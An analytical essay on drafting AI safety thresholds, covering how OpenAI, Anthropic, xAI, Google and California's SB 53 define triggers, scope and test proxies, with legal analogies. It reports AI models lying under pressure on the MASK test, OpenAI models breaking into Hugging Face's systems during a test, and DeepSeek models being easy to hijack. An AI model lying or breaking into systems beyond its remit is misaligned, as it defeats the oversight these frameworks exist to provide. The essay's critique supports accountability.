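Safety frameworks contain many words like "control" and "suit". They often add a comparison, because a model is dangerous only if it offers more than people already have. For example, OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

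To define "meaningful", a drafter has to set a numerical threshold, and has to decide whether it is a ratio or a difference before choosing its size. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The company can accurately call that an increase of less than one percentage point, and a critic can accurately call it a tenfold increase.

The fixed date is a good idea because a comparison with whatever tools exist at the time would measure each new model against last year's. Five releases in a row might each raise a novice's chance by three percentage points. No single increase would look meaningful, so the trigger might never fire, even though the total increase was fifteen points.

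But nobody can now run the comparison with 2021. Testers would need a control group that works with the tools of that year, and the search engines of 2021 no longer exist. Today's search engines put AI-written answers above the links, the web contains years of AI-written text, and the volunteers may have spent those years learning from chatbots. Banning chatbots from the test would recreate 2026 without AI rather than 2021. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by running the control group early, publishing its success rate and writing that figure into the trigger. One of Anthropic's weapons thresholds uses a more practical baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, because a developer that has kept its old models can still run them.

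OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is harder to apply. A model is High if it helps the company's researchers as much as a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for each of them would, compared with their baseline in 2024. "Highly performant" and "mid-career" are vague, and researchers who joined in 2025 have no 2024 baseline at the company. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI also did not give each of its researchers a human assistant in 2024 and measure the gain, so there is no measured gain to compare a model's effect with.

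The Critical level for self-improvement contains a much better comparison. One way to reach it is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a baseline of about twenty weeks. The named models and the fraction tell readers what pace is meant, though they would still argue over whether it had continued "sustainably for several months".

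The cybersecurity threshold doesn't say which date's standards determine whether a target is "reasonably hardened". Defenders have spent 2026 patching flaws that AI systems found, so a network with ordinary defences is probably harder to break into than it was a year ago. The same model might beat a reasonably hardened target in January and fail against one in December. That may be the right result, since the danger depends on current defences, but two testers who worked in different months could disagree and both be correct. A drafter could instead specify a target that has every security update released at least 30 days before the test, is set up according to a named edition of a published security guide, and has a stated number of people on watch.

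### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has tried several ways of fixing these faults in its trigger for AI that does AI research. It worries that such a model could speed up progress until Anthropic's safety work can't keep pace. The current wording is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, whose changelog goes back to 2023. The table shows how the trigger changed. "Effective" computing power, in the second row, counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

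| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective computing power |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two conditions, now as separate thresholds. Acceleration is dramatic if one year brings two years' worth of the average growth of 2018–2024 |
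| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As before, with a clarification that the pace of progress in AI capabilities must double, which is different from doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or a doubled pace that Anthropic observes or expects, plausibly due in large part to automation, and likely to lead to still more acceleration |

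Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, had the most definite baseline. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. Two years of that growth in one year would be 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. Someone could dispute the estimate, but the dates were fixed and in the past.

In version 3.4 Anthropic has to make two comparisons instead. One is with the fastest pace it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The other is with the pace it would expect without such help, which nobody can observe because Anthropic's researchers now use AI every day. The company changed the wording partly to settle whether progress should count if it stays level only because AI is making up for a slowdown in everything else. Anthropic decided that it should not.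 It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A trigger about an entry-level researcher was no easier to apply, though it looked simpler. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its models had already reached the ceiling of most of its autonomy tests, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the key question was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero.

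Five of the 16 chose something higher. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but it is evidence that the wording was unclear. If some of 16 insiders read the condition differently from the company that wrote it, outsiders with a stake in the answer would be no more likely to agree on what it means.

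METR, which saw the questions, criticised much of the survey, including the small sample and the coarse answers. It pointed out that the introduction told staff their replies would help rule a higher safety level "out or in", and that a heading described capabilities "we don't expect to see". Only people with worrying answers got a follow-up message. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

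In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out the entry-level threshold took judgements "more subjective than we would like". That spring, it surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance with three months of work on its tools. The threshold was no longer defined by entry-level work, and Anthropic concluded in the card that the model did not cross it, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its main reason was that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. Mowshowitz replied that the results were consistent with the model being unable to replace a junior researcher, but did not rule out that it could.

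The evidence on pace had a similar gap. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a companion summary, records Anthropic's finding that capabilities, measured by a composite of test scores, were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. Most of that range is above two. Anthropic attributed the increase to human research, so it did not treat the threshold as met. Two readers could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether human research caused the increase.

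The clarification in version 3.1 mattered a good deal. BestHub's *Anthropic Warns AI Self‑Improvement Is Accelerating, Calls for Global Pause* reports that in a survey of 130 staff that spring, the median respondent reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. If "doubling" had meant researchers' productivity, as some readers of version 3.0 thought it might, the staff's own estimates would have put Anthropic past the threshold. There are good reasons to reject that meaning. People misjudge their own productivity, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still wait weeks for a training run. A comment on Redwood Research's blog adds that having AI changes what work a company does, so the old job is no longer there to compare with. But Anthropic should have clarified the phrase before the first release, because one group of readers could think the threshold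 had been met while another thought it was far off.

By August the dispute was over whether the acceleration from AI had reached a factor of two. Anthropic's public risk report put it below two, but the private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, whose outside assessment used the private figures, calculated 1.97 from one of them. The threshold now had a number in it, but the case was still borderline because the uncertainty in the measurement was larger than the gap between the estimate and the threshold.

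In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through three versions of the company's stock market filing. In the November 2 version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. In the November 10 version of the filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, and gave as its reasons its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models.

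The statements are compatible, since the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expectations is sensible because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is over. But an outsider can't check an expectation, and as Zinner notes, the filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date. It is also unclear what meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to do. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and said it was still evaluating the implications. The policy does require a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, but only when the report covers a model that "crosses the threshold". That condition is hard to apply when Anthropic has met the threshold through its overall pace and no particular model has met it.

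### The case for leaving words vague

Lawyers often choose vague wording on purpose. They call a precise instruction a rule and a vague one a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow compared a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. For Kaplow, the two differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. Legislators who set a speed limit do that work once, in advance, for every driver. If they write "excessive", drivers have to guess, and courts do the work afterwards in each case that reaches them. A rule is therefore worth the effort of drafting when the same conduct comes up again and again. When conduct is rare or varied, most of the effort of writing detailed rules goes into situations that never arise.

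Robert Scott and George Triantis made a related argument about contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). Parties can spend money at the front end, negotiating precise terms, or at the back end, litigating vague ones. They incur the back-end cost only if a dispute arises. By then the court knows which of many possible outcomes occurred, so it can look at the evidence that turned out to matter. The parties can also guide the court in advance, for instance by specifying who must prove what or by listing some specific duties alongside the general one.

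By this reasoning, capability thresholds are good candidates for standards, because a company may meet each one only once, with a model nobody can describe when the policy is written. Precise terms have also caused problems for Anthropic. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company once finished three days late, a delay it says improved the tests. The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer in the evaluations, which Anthropic's methods could not reliably measure. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance and instead required a reasoned case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that its most accurate tests changed too often to specify in advance, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict.

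### A vague standard that works

Merger contracts show that a standard can serve people with opposed interests and billions of dollars at stake. Months usually pass between signing and completion, so the contract lets the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect". Contracts rarely attach a percentage to "material", and some define the term circularly, as an event that has a material adverse effect on the business.

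Tyson Foods agreed at the start of 2001 to buy IBP, a large meatpacker. IBP's first-quarter earnings then came in 64 percent below those of a year before, and Tyson tried to withdraw. In *IBP v Tyson* (2001), Leo Strine, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery who was applying New York law, made the vague phrase more definite. He held that a buyer can withdraw only if an unexpected event substantially threatens the target's overall earning power in a "durationally-significant" way. One bad quarter in a business with regular ups and downs was not enough, and he ordered Tyson to complete the purchase.

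In 2008 another Delaware judge added that the decline should last years, not months, and that the buyer has to prove it. In *Akorn v Fresenius* (2018), the German company Fresenius had agreed to buy Akorn, a maker of generic drugs, for $4.3 billion, but Akorn's business collapsed as competitors arrived. Its revenue fell by about a quarter in 2017 and its operating profit disappeared. Judge Travis Laster found that the decline had lasted a full year and showed no sign of ending. He also found serious failures in Akorn's data and regulatory compliance, which he estimated would cost about $900 million, or 21 percent of its value under the deal. He ruled that Fresenius could end the deal, making it the first buyer to win on this ground in Delaware, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision.

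A percentage in the contract might have worked less well than the word "material". A rule that released the buyer after any 50 percent fall in quarterly earnings would have let Tyson out of its deal because of one bad winter, while a steady decline of 30 percent a year could destroy a company without ever triggering the rule. "Material" let the judges consider how long the harm would last as well as its size. It also allowed a quick ruling, as Akorn sued in April 2018 and the court had decided the case by October.

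### When the company is its own judge

The judges in these cases had no stake in the result. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk, and the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Under the same arrangement, Akorn would have decided whether its own business had collapsed. Fresenius could also demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, whereas someone who doubts an AI company's decision usually has to work from what the company has published.

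Laster could rely on Strine's reading of the phrase, and lawyers who draft merger agreements today rely on both judges' readings. Anthropic has started to build a similar body of precedent by publishing its reasons for each decision, at more length than the law requires. But it reworded the threshold four times between October 2024 and July 2026, so its reasoning about Opus 4.6 is of little help in deciding how the current text applies to Mythos 5.2. The company also has no obligation to follow its earlier reasoning.

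Scott and Triantis see hindsight as the other great advantage of standards, but an AI developer can't wait for hindsight. Laster had a year of bad accounts to look at, and a wrong decision would have lost somebody money. If a company waits for a year of evidence that AI is speeding up its research, it will already have done a year of that faster research.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that in these conditions, a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the developer to act as if it had crossed. In effect, he expects companies to treat even their precise rules as standards and to apply those standards themselves. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions this way so far, but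 he still wants companies to honour a threshold when they think a case shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

Anthropic concedes in its policy that its flexible recommendations allow developers' ideas of good risk assessment to differ greatly, and says the best remedy is probably for third parties to judge every frontier developer's arguments. Kaplow's case for standards depends on someone deciding later what a standard requires. SB 53 gives California's courts a chance to interpret some of the policy's language, but they have not yet said what "meaningful" or "reasonably hardened" requires.

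Until somebody does, a drafter can get some of the benefit of a standard by using it only to add cases to a numerical rule. The promise about large-scale deployment could cover any release to more than 10,000 people in a week, and also any smaller release that the developer judges to carry a similar risk. The company would then gain nothing by reading the second part narrowly once a release had passed the number. Anthropic made the kind of judgement the second part allows in November, when it declared the threshold met before any released model had met it. If there were a numerical floor as well, a company could still make that cautious call, but it could not dismiss a figure above the floor.

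## Which model, which version and which date the trigger covers

Even a threshold of 10,000 people leaves room to argue about what to count. Suppose a developer offers a model to 6,000 people through its own app and to another 6,000 through a partner's. The commitment applies if this counts as one release, but not if it counts as two. The developer and its critics could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the commitment covers the case.

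### One occurrence or two

In 2001 the property developer Larry Silverstein took a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center. His insurance provided $3.5 billion "per occurrence", according to Mondaq's *911 an occurrence that changed the world*. On September 11 hijackers flew a plane into each of the twin towers, about sixteen minutes apart. Nobody in the litigation disputed those facts. If the attack was one occurrence, the insurers owed at most $3.5 billion. Silverstein said it was two, and by his reckoning they owed $6.7 billion, as Insurance Journal (2002) reported.

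More than twenty insurers had agreed to provide the cover, but nearly all had signed only short temporary contracts, called binders, and had not yet issued full policies. Silverstein's broker had sent some of them its own standard form, WilProp. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Single occurrence ruling* notes that this form treated a "series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. A rival form from the insurer Travelers used "occurrence" without defining it.

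Three insurers that had agreed to WilProp won early, though they had provided only about $112 million of the cover. A federal appeals court upheld their win in 2003, in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*. The court also held that "occurrence" was ambiguous where it was left undefined, so a jury would have to decide what the parties had meant by it. Both sides welcomed the decision. *Jury must decide occurrence issue* (2003) quotes an executive at the insurer Swiss Re as "ecstatic" and Silverstein's spokesman as "fully confident" about the jury.

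Two trials followed in 2004. The first jury found that all but three of the insurers before it had accepted the WilProp form. The second jury considered nine insurers whose contracts lacked the WilProp definition, and found two occurrences. The appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Insurance Coverage Observer* (2007). The same attack was therefore one event for some insurers and two for others, and Silverstein could recover at most about $4.6 billion.

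WilProp's definition was imprecise, since "similar" is a matter of degree, but its rule for adding separate losses together was enough to settle the case for everyone who had signed it. Safety commitments need the same kind of rule for deciding when something counts as a second model, because developers run one set of weights in several modes, sell it under several names and keep training it after release.

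### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear trigger. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes when pressured to lie. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI's safety report for the model, *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, which is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

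Gallagher takes xAI's position to be that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. xAI did not mention the limit in the card, so readers have to infer that exemption. It wrote that the model was for "agentic coding", meaning programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools, and that it did not expect wide use of the model as a general-purpose assistant. The results therefore "do not currently pose serious concerns". Earlier in the card, xAI explained that it ran the test, along with most of the others it gave Grok 4, its main model, because people could use the coding model for general chat. xAI apparently thought possible general use was enough reason to run the test but not to act on the result.

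The excuse has some merit, because many of the lies a chatbot might tell the public would never come up while a model edits code. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong critique, questions how agentic coding could be irrelevant to losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that the danger is greater in agentic coding than in chat. xAI could have limited its promise to general-purpose assistants when it wrote the framework. Critics would have objected, but they would have known what the promise covered before they saw the score.

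The next model, Grok 4 Fast, released that September, fell on both sides of the limit. It could either reason before answering or skip the reasoning to save time. Microsoft Azure's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a MASK dishonesty rate of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without it. xAI kept its promise if the promise covers only the model's most honest setting, but not if it covers every setting that customers can choose.

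Gallagher also reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49 percent, just below the threshold. This is almost certainly a dishonesty rate, because xAI reports the share of lies in its model cards, and a model that was honest only 49 percent of the time would probably have exceeded the threshold. The margin is only one point, so the choice of setting or version could easily change the result.

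By August 2026 the figure had fallen to 1.9 percent, for Grok 4.6. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports this result on a regraded test, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The new grading may well be fairer, but nobody can compare the 1.9 percent directly with the old limit, so a commitment has to specify the version of both the test and the model.

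### When an update makes a new model

Google relied on two models being the same, whereas xAI had relied on a difference. According to Gallagher, Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

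The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that the results had shown the launch to be safe. A week after the update, Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a new model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, customers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

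Google's first answer treats a model as a set of weights and a mode as only a way of running it. Engineers often talk this way, but what a model can do also depends on how long it may reason and which tools it has. The clause's test is whether the update brought a material increase in performance, and it doesn't mention weights. A score that nearly triples looks material whether or not the weights changed.

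Google could have made a better argument from the clause itself, which doesn't specify what kind of performance it means. Because the clause is part of a safety framework, it might cover only performance on dangerous tasks, and a model can improve at puzzles without getting better at planning an attack. Google's second answer is also stronger than its first. If the framework required Google to evaluate the update but not to publish the results, Google may have done what it promised. Outsiders can't tell, because they haven't seen the additional evaluations or any statement of which model Google ran them on.

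SB 53 leaves much the same question to companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses a July draft that required developers to publish a report before or when they deployed a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The draft set no test for "substantially" and instead had each developer describe how it would decide which changes counted, so a developer that wanted to publish fewer reports could choose a test that few updates would meet.

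### Computing power as a scope rule

The legislature did set a numerical threshold for which models SB 53 covers. The National Law Review explains that a frontier model is one that a developer trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs.

The count includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as well as those used for the original run. Suppose a developer uses 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and 0.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> to turn it into an assistant. The total is 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the law doesn't cover the model. If an update six months later uses another 0.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the total reaches 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the updated model is a frontier model. Without this rule, a company could stay under the threshold by dividing its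 training into stages.

The definition doesn't mention the operations one model performs to produce training data for another, so two developers could count the same work differently. For example, xAI used its Grok 4.5 models to write some of the training examples for Grok 4.6.

Computing power has advantages as a scope rule. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but can measure a capability only once the model exists. The number is also hard to reinterpret later. The July 2025 draft listed sensible criteria for revising the threshold, including whether a developer could tell in advance that the law would cover it, how complex the calculation was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

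Outsiders may misjudge which models California's compute threshold covers. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders who applied California's definition using those estimates could therefore have wrongly concluded that the law covered some of these models.

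*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, so the counting rule doesn't put the models back over the threshold. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that the company's Mythos and Fable models used more. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report at deployment applies only when the model being deployed is itself a frontier model, so it seems not to cover most of the year's Claude releases. Anthropic publishes reports on its major models anyway.

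Soon after *California SB 53* (2025) passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could produce riskier models below the law's threshold. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models fell below the threshold even though American government testers had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

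The capabilities that worry people now take less computing power to produce, so any fixed computing-power threshold will cover fewer of the dangerous models each year. Kaplan's post is mainly about another possible common limit, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A drafter who keeps a computing-power threshold should probably set it far lower than California did and use it only to exclude models that are plainly too small to matter.

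### Release, preview and internal use

Scope also includes the event from which time is counted, usually "deployment" or "release". The July 2025 draft of SB 53 defined deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excluded access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The enacted law kept this definition almost unchanged. Under this definition, a beta test with paying customers is a deployment, but giving the model to an outside safety tester is not. A developer's own employees aren't third parties, so all of them can use a model every day without the developer having deployed it.

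The draft of California's *SB 53* covered internal use separately, requiring developers to publish assessments of the resulting catastrophic risk on a schedule they chose. The final version requires developers to send these assessments to a state office and exempts them from public records requests, so the public can't check whether a developer has made one. OpenAI's disputed clause on GPT-5.3-Codex at least named internal deployment as a separate trigger.

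A model can also do harm before anyone has deployed it in either sense. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. A change to the bill in the legislature probably explains this. The July 2025 draft covered a loss of control that caused death, injury or damage to property, but the enacted law requires death or bodily injury. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for a stronger law, with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

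Even a release to customers may not have a single date. BestHub's *Grok Code Fast 1* reports that xAI's coding model had quietly appeared on some programming platforms under the codename Sonic earlier in the week of its launch. Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether xAI would release Grok Code Fast 1 by the day before the launch. Programmers were already using the model, but xAI had not announced anything by that name. Polymarket's usual rules for AI releases count an open beta but not a closed one, and they require a public announcement, so the question would probably have resolved "No". The preview would count under SB 53's definition of "deploy", because third parties could use the model.

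Each answer suits its purpose. Traders need a date they can look up, and an announcement provides one. A safety commitment is about people's exposure to the model, which starts when they get access, whatever the developer calls the release. If the commitment requires testing to finish before "launch", a developer could run a preview for weeks beforehand with its tests incomplete.

The deadline for testing needs to specify a version as well as a date, because developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. xAI ran the dishonesty test on the final version of Grok Code Fast 1, but tested for help with weapons and hacking on a "near-release" version. Testing an earlier version is a reasonable way to save time if the last changes are small, but xAI did not say how the two versions differed. Results can change after release too. xAI dated its Grok 4.6 card August 12, 2026, and revised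 it five days later to correct several results, including the one for MASK. If the corrected figure had been over a limit, a commitment that required only a passing result "at release" would have left it unclear what should happen next.

### Wording that fixes scope

A drafter can prevent most of these disputes with four short provisions. The numbers here are illustrative, and anyone drafting a real commitment would need to justify their own.

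1. **Family.** The commitment covers every model the developer trains and every model it makes from one of these by further training, merging or compression. It covers each model in every setting and with every tool that the developer lets anyone use, and the most dangerous result among them counts.
2. **Material change.** The developer repeats the full evaluation if, since the last one, it has added 5 percent or more to the model's total training operations, introduced a new mode or tool, or seen a score on any listed test rise by ten percentage points or the errors fall by a third. It also repeats the evaluation if six months have passed.
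3. **Exclusions.** A model is outside the commitment only if the developer published the exclusion, with reasons, before running the test.
4. **Release.** A model's release date is the first day on which anyone can use it, under any name, for a purpose other than testing it. "Anyone" includes the developer's employees.

Under the first provision, the 63 percent result for Grok 4 Fast would count, because customers could turn reasoning off. Under the third, xAI could exempt a coding model, but only before learning that the model lied on 71.9 percent of the questions. Under the fourth, Grok Code Fast 1 would count as released by the time Sonic appeared, and probably earlier, when xAI's own staff began to use it.

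The updated Deep Think would need a new evaluation under the second provision if ARC-AGI-2 were on the list. It scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and the error rate fell from 68.9 percent to 15.4 percent, a drop of more than three-quarters. The test based on errors is for models that already score well. A model at 93 percent can't gain ten points, but a rise to 96 percent removes over 40 percent of its remaining errors. Counting from the last full evaluation, rather than the last release, stops a developer from making a large change through a series of small updates without a new evaluation.

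The third provision includes models by default, so it will cover some harmless ones. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept the same drawback in a related proposal. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, so they must define which activities count. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, partly because companies might relabel their activities to escape the limit. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how the definition classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity contributes. They note that counting everything a company does would be simplest, and they allow exceptions mainly so that companies can use the rest of their computing power for safety and for serving customers.

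Developers would reasonably object that they make hundreds of small variants and can't fully evaluate each one. A commitment could let them reuse the results of the strongest model in a family for its other variants, on the assumption that a weaker model is no more dangerous. That assumption is fairly safe for capabilities but not for behaviour. Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 in every category of dangerous capability that xAI measured, but had a higher dishonesty rate. So a developer could reuse the stronger model's results on weapons and hacking, but would still have to test whether the variant lies.

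## Test scores, the capabilities they stand for, and the burden of proof

A test of whether a model lies comes fairly close to the behaviour that people worry about. Most dangerous capabilities are harder to test, so testers have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the capability, as in Karnofsky's weapons trial. For hacking, the proxies are puzzles, practice networks and known software flaws.

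A commitment can prevent some disputes about a proxy by stating how the model's score will be used. The score may define the threshold, so that any model that reaches it has met the trigger regardless of anything else. It may be one piece of evidence to weigh with others. Or it may be an early warning, which obliges the developer to test further or prepare safeguards but doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. If the commitment doesn't specify which, people will argue about the score's role even when they agree on the score.

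### Anthropic's 50 percent mark

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had this problem. Its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), would apply to a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, "as defined by" a 50 percent success rate on tasks in an appendix. Those words make the number a definition. But the appendix called its tests warning signs and its five tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change. Anthropic's May 2024 report on its evaluations called the mark a "yellow line", which also sounds like a warning. Another part of the policy suggested that the mark included a safety buffer, in which case a model would reach it before becoming dangerous.

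An outside reader accused Anthropic of ignoring its own policy. As the reader interpreted the policy, a model that could solve half the tasks at least a tenth of the time had reached ASL-3, and Anthropic would have to formally amend the text before treating that threshold as only a warning. No model had reached the threshold, so Anthropic had not yet broken any promise. In October 2024 the reader withdrew the accusation with a "mea culpa", having decided that the policy was ambiguous and committed Anthropic to less than it had seemed to.

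According to the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the trouble arose because the threshold depended on a kind of task that takes an expert two to eight hours, and the five tasks in the appendix were only samples. One participant who reread the policy thought this was basically right but "a bit confusing". Anthropic had replaced the sample tasks with others, and it conceded that readers could have thought the old policy required an amendment before making the change.

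A trigger is easiest to resolve when a number defines the threshold, but another commenter pointed out a problem with this. If the threshold is defined as a score of 50 percent, a model counts as safe whenever its testers fail to draw out what it can do. A drafter can avoid this by making the score decisive in one direction only. A score of 50 percent or more would prove that the model had met the trigger, but after a lower score the developer would still have to argue from other evidence that it had not.

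### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High

OpenAI took the opposite approach with its cybersecurity tests, where a low score could rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold but a high score could not prove that it had. Under its framework, OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The company then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

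For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm, and found that each had required the same three skills. It chose one test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string | Solving the puzzle in any of 12 attempts | About equal |
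| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications | Solving the task in a single attempt, averaged over three runs | 90% and 87% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts | 12 and 8 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI described excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. This did not prove the model was High, since the tests lack the active defenders and clutter of a real network. But OpenAI could no longer use a failed test to rule out a High rating, so it treated the model as High. It called the three pass marks "canary thresholds", meaning early warnings, although passing them activated the safeguards for a High model. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which of those safeguards applied.

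This method is safe only if any dangerous model would pass all three tests. That is doubtful for CVE-Bench, which covers only web applications. OpenAI notes that flaws in these have less operational relevance than flaws in operating systems. A model that was erratic on web applications but excellent at breaking into operating systems would fail this "necessary" test and still be dangerous.

The number of attempts also changes what a pass means. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt. On a Cyber Range scenario, it has a 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or 81 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so it will probably pass. On CVE-Bench, the same model would score about 10 percent. Both rules are useful because some attackers can keep trying and others will be caught after the first failure. But if the trigger is only that a model "can complete" a task,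 each side can choose the rule it prefers.

### Three points on 34 tasks

The gap on CVE-Bench may have mattered a lot. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High, and OpenAI used CVE-Bench to test consistency. It called the new model's slightly better result "a potential indicator for Cyber High". The text of the system card gives no pass mark for any of the three cyber tests, though it gives one for a biology test (36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile). If GPT-5.2-Codex failed on CVE-Bench, the pass mark must have been above 87 percent and no higher than 90.

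OpenAI ran 34 tasks, too few to reliably separate scores of 90 and 87 percent. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 90 percent that is √(0.9 × 0.1/34), or about 5.1 percentage points, and for 87 percent it is about 5.8. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is therefore √(5.1² + 5.8²), or about 7.7 points, so two runs of the same model could easily produce a gap of 3 points.

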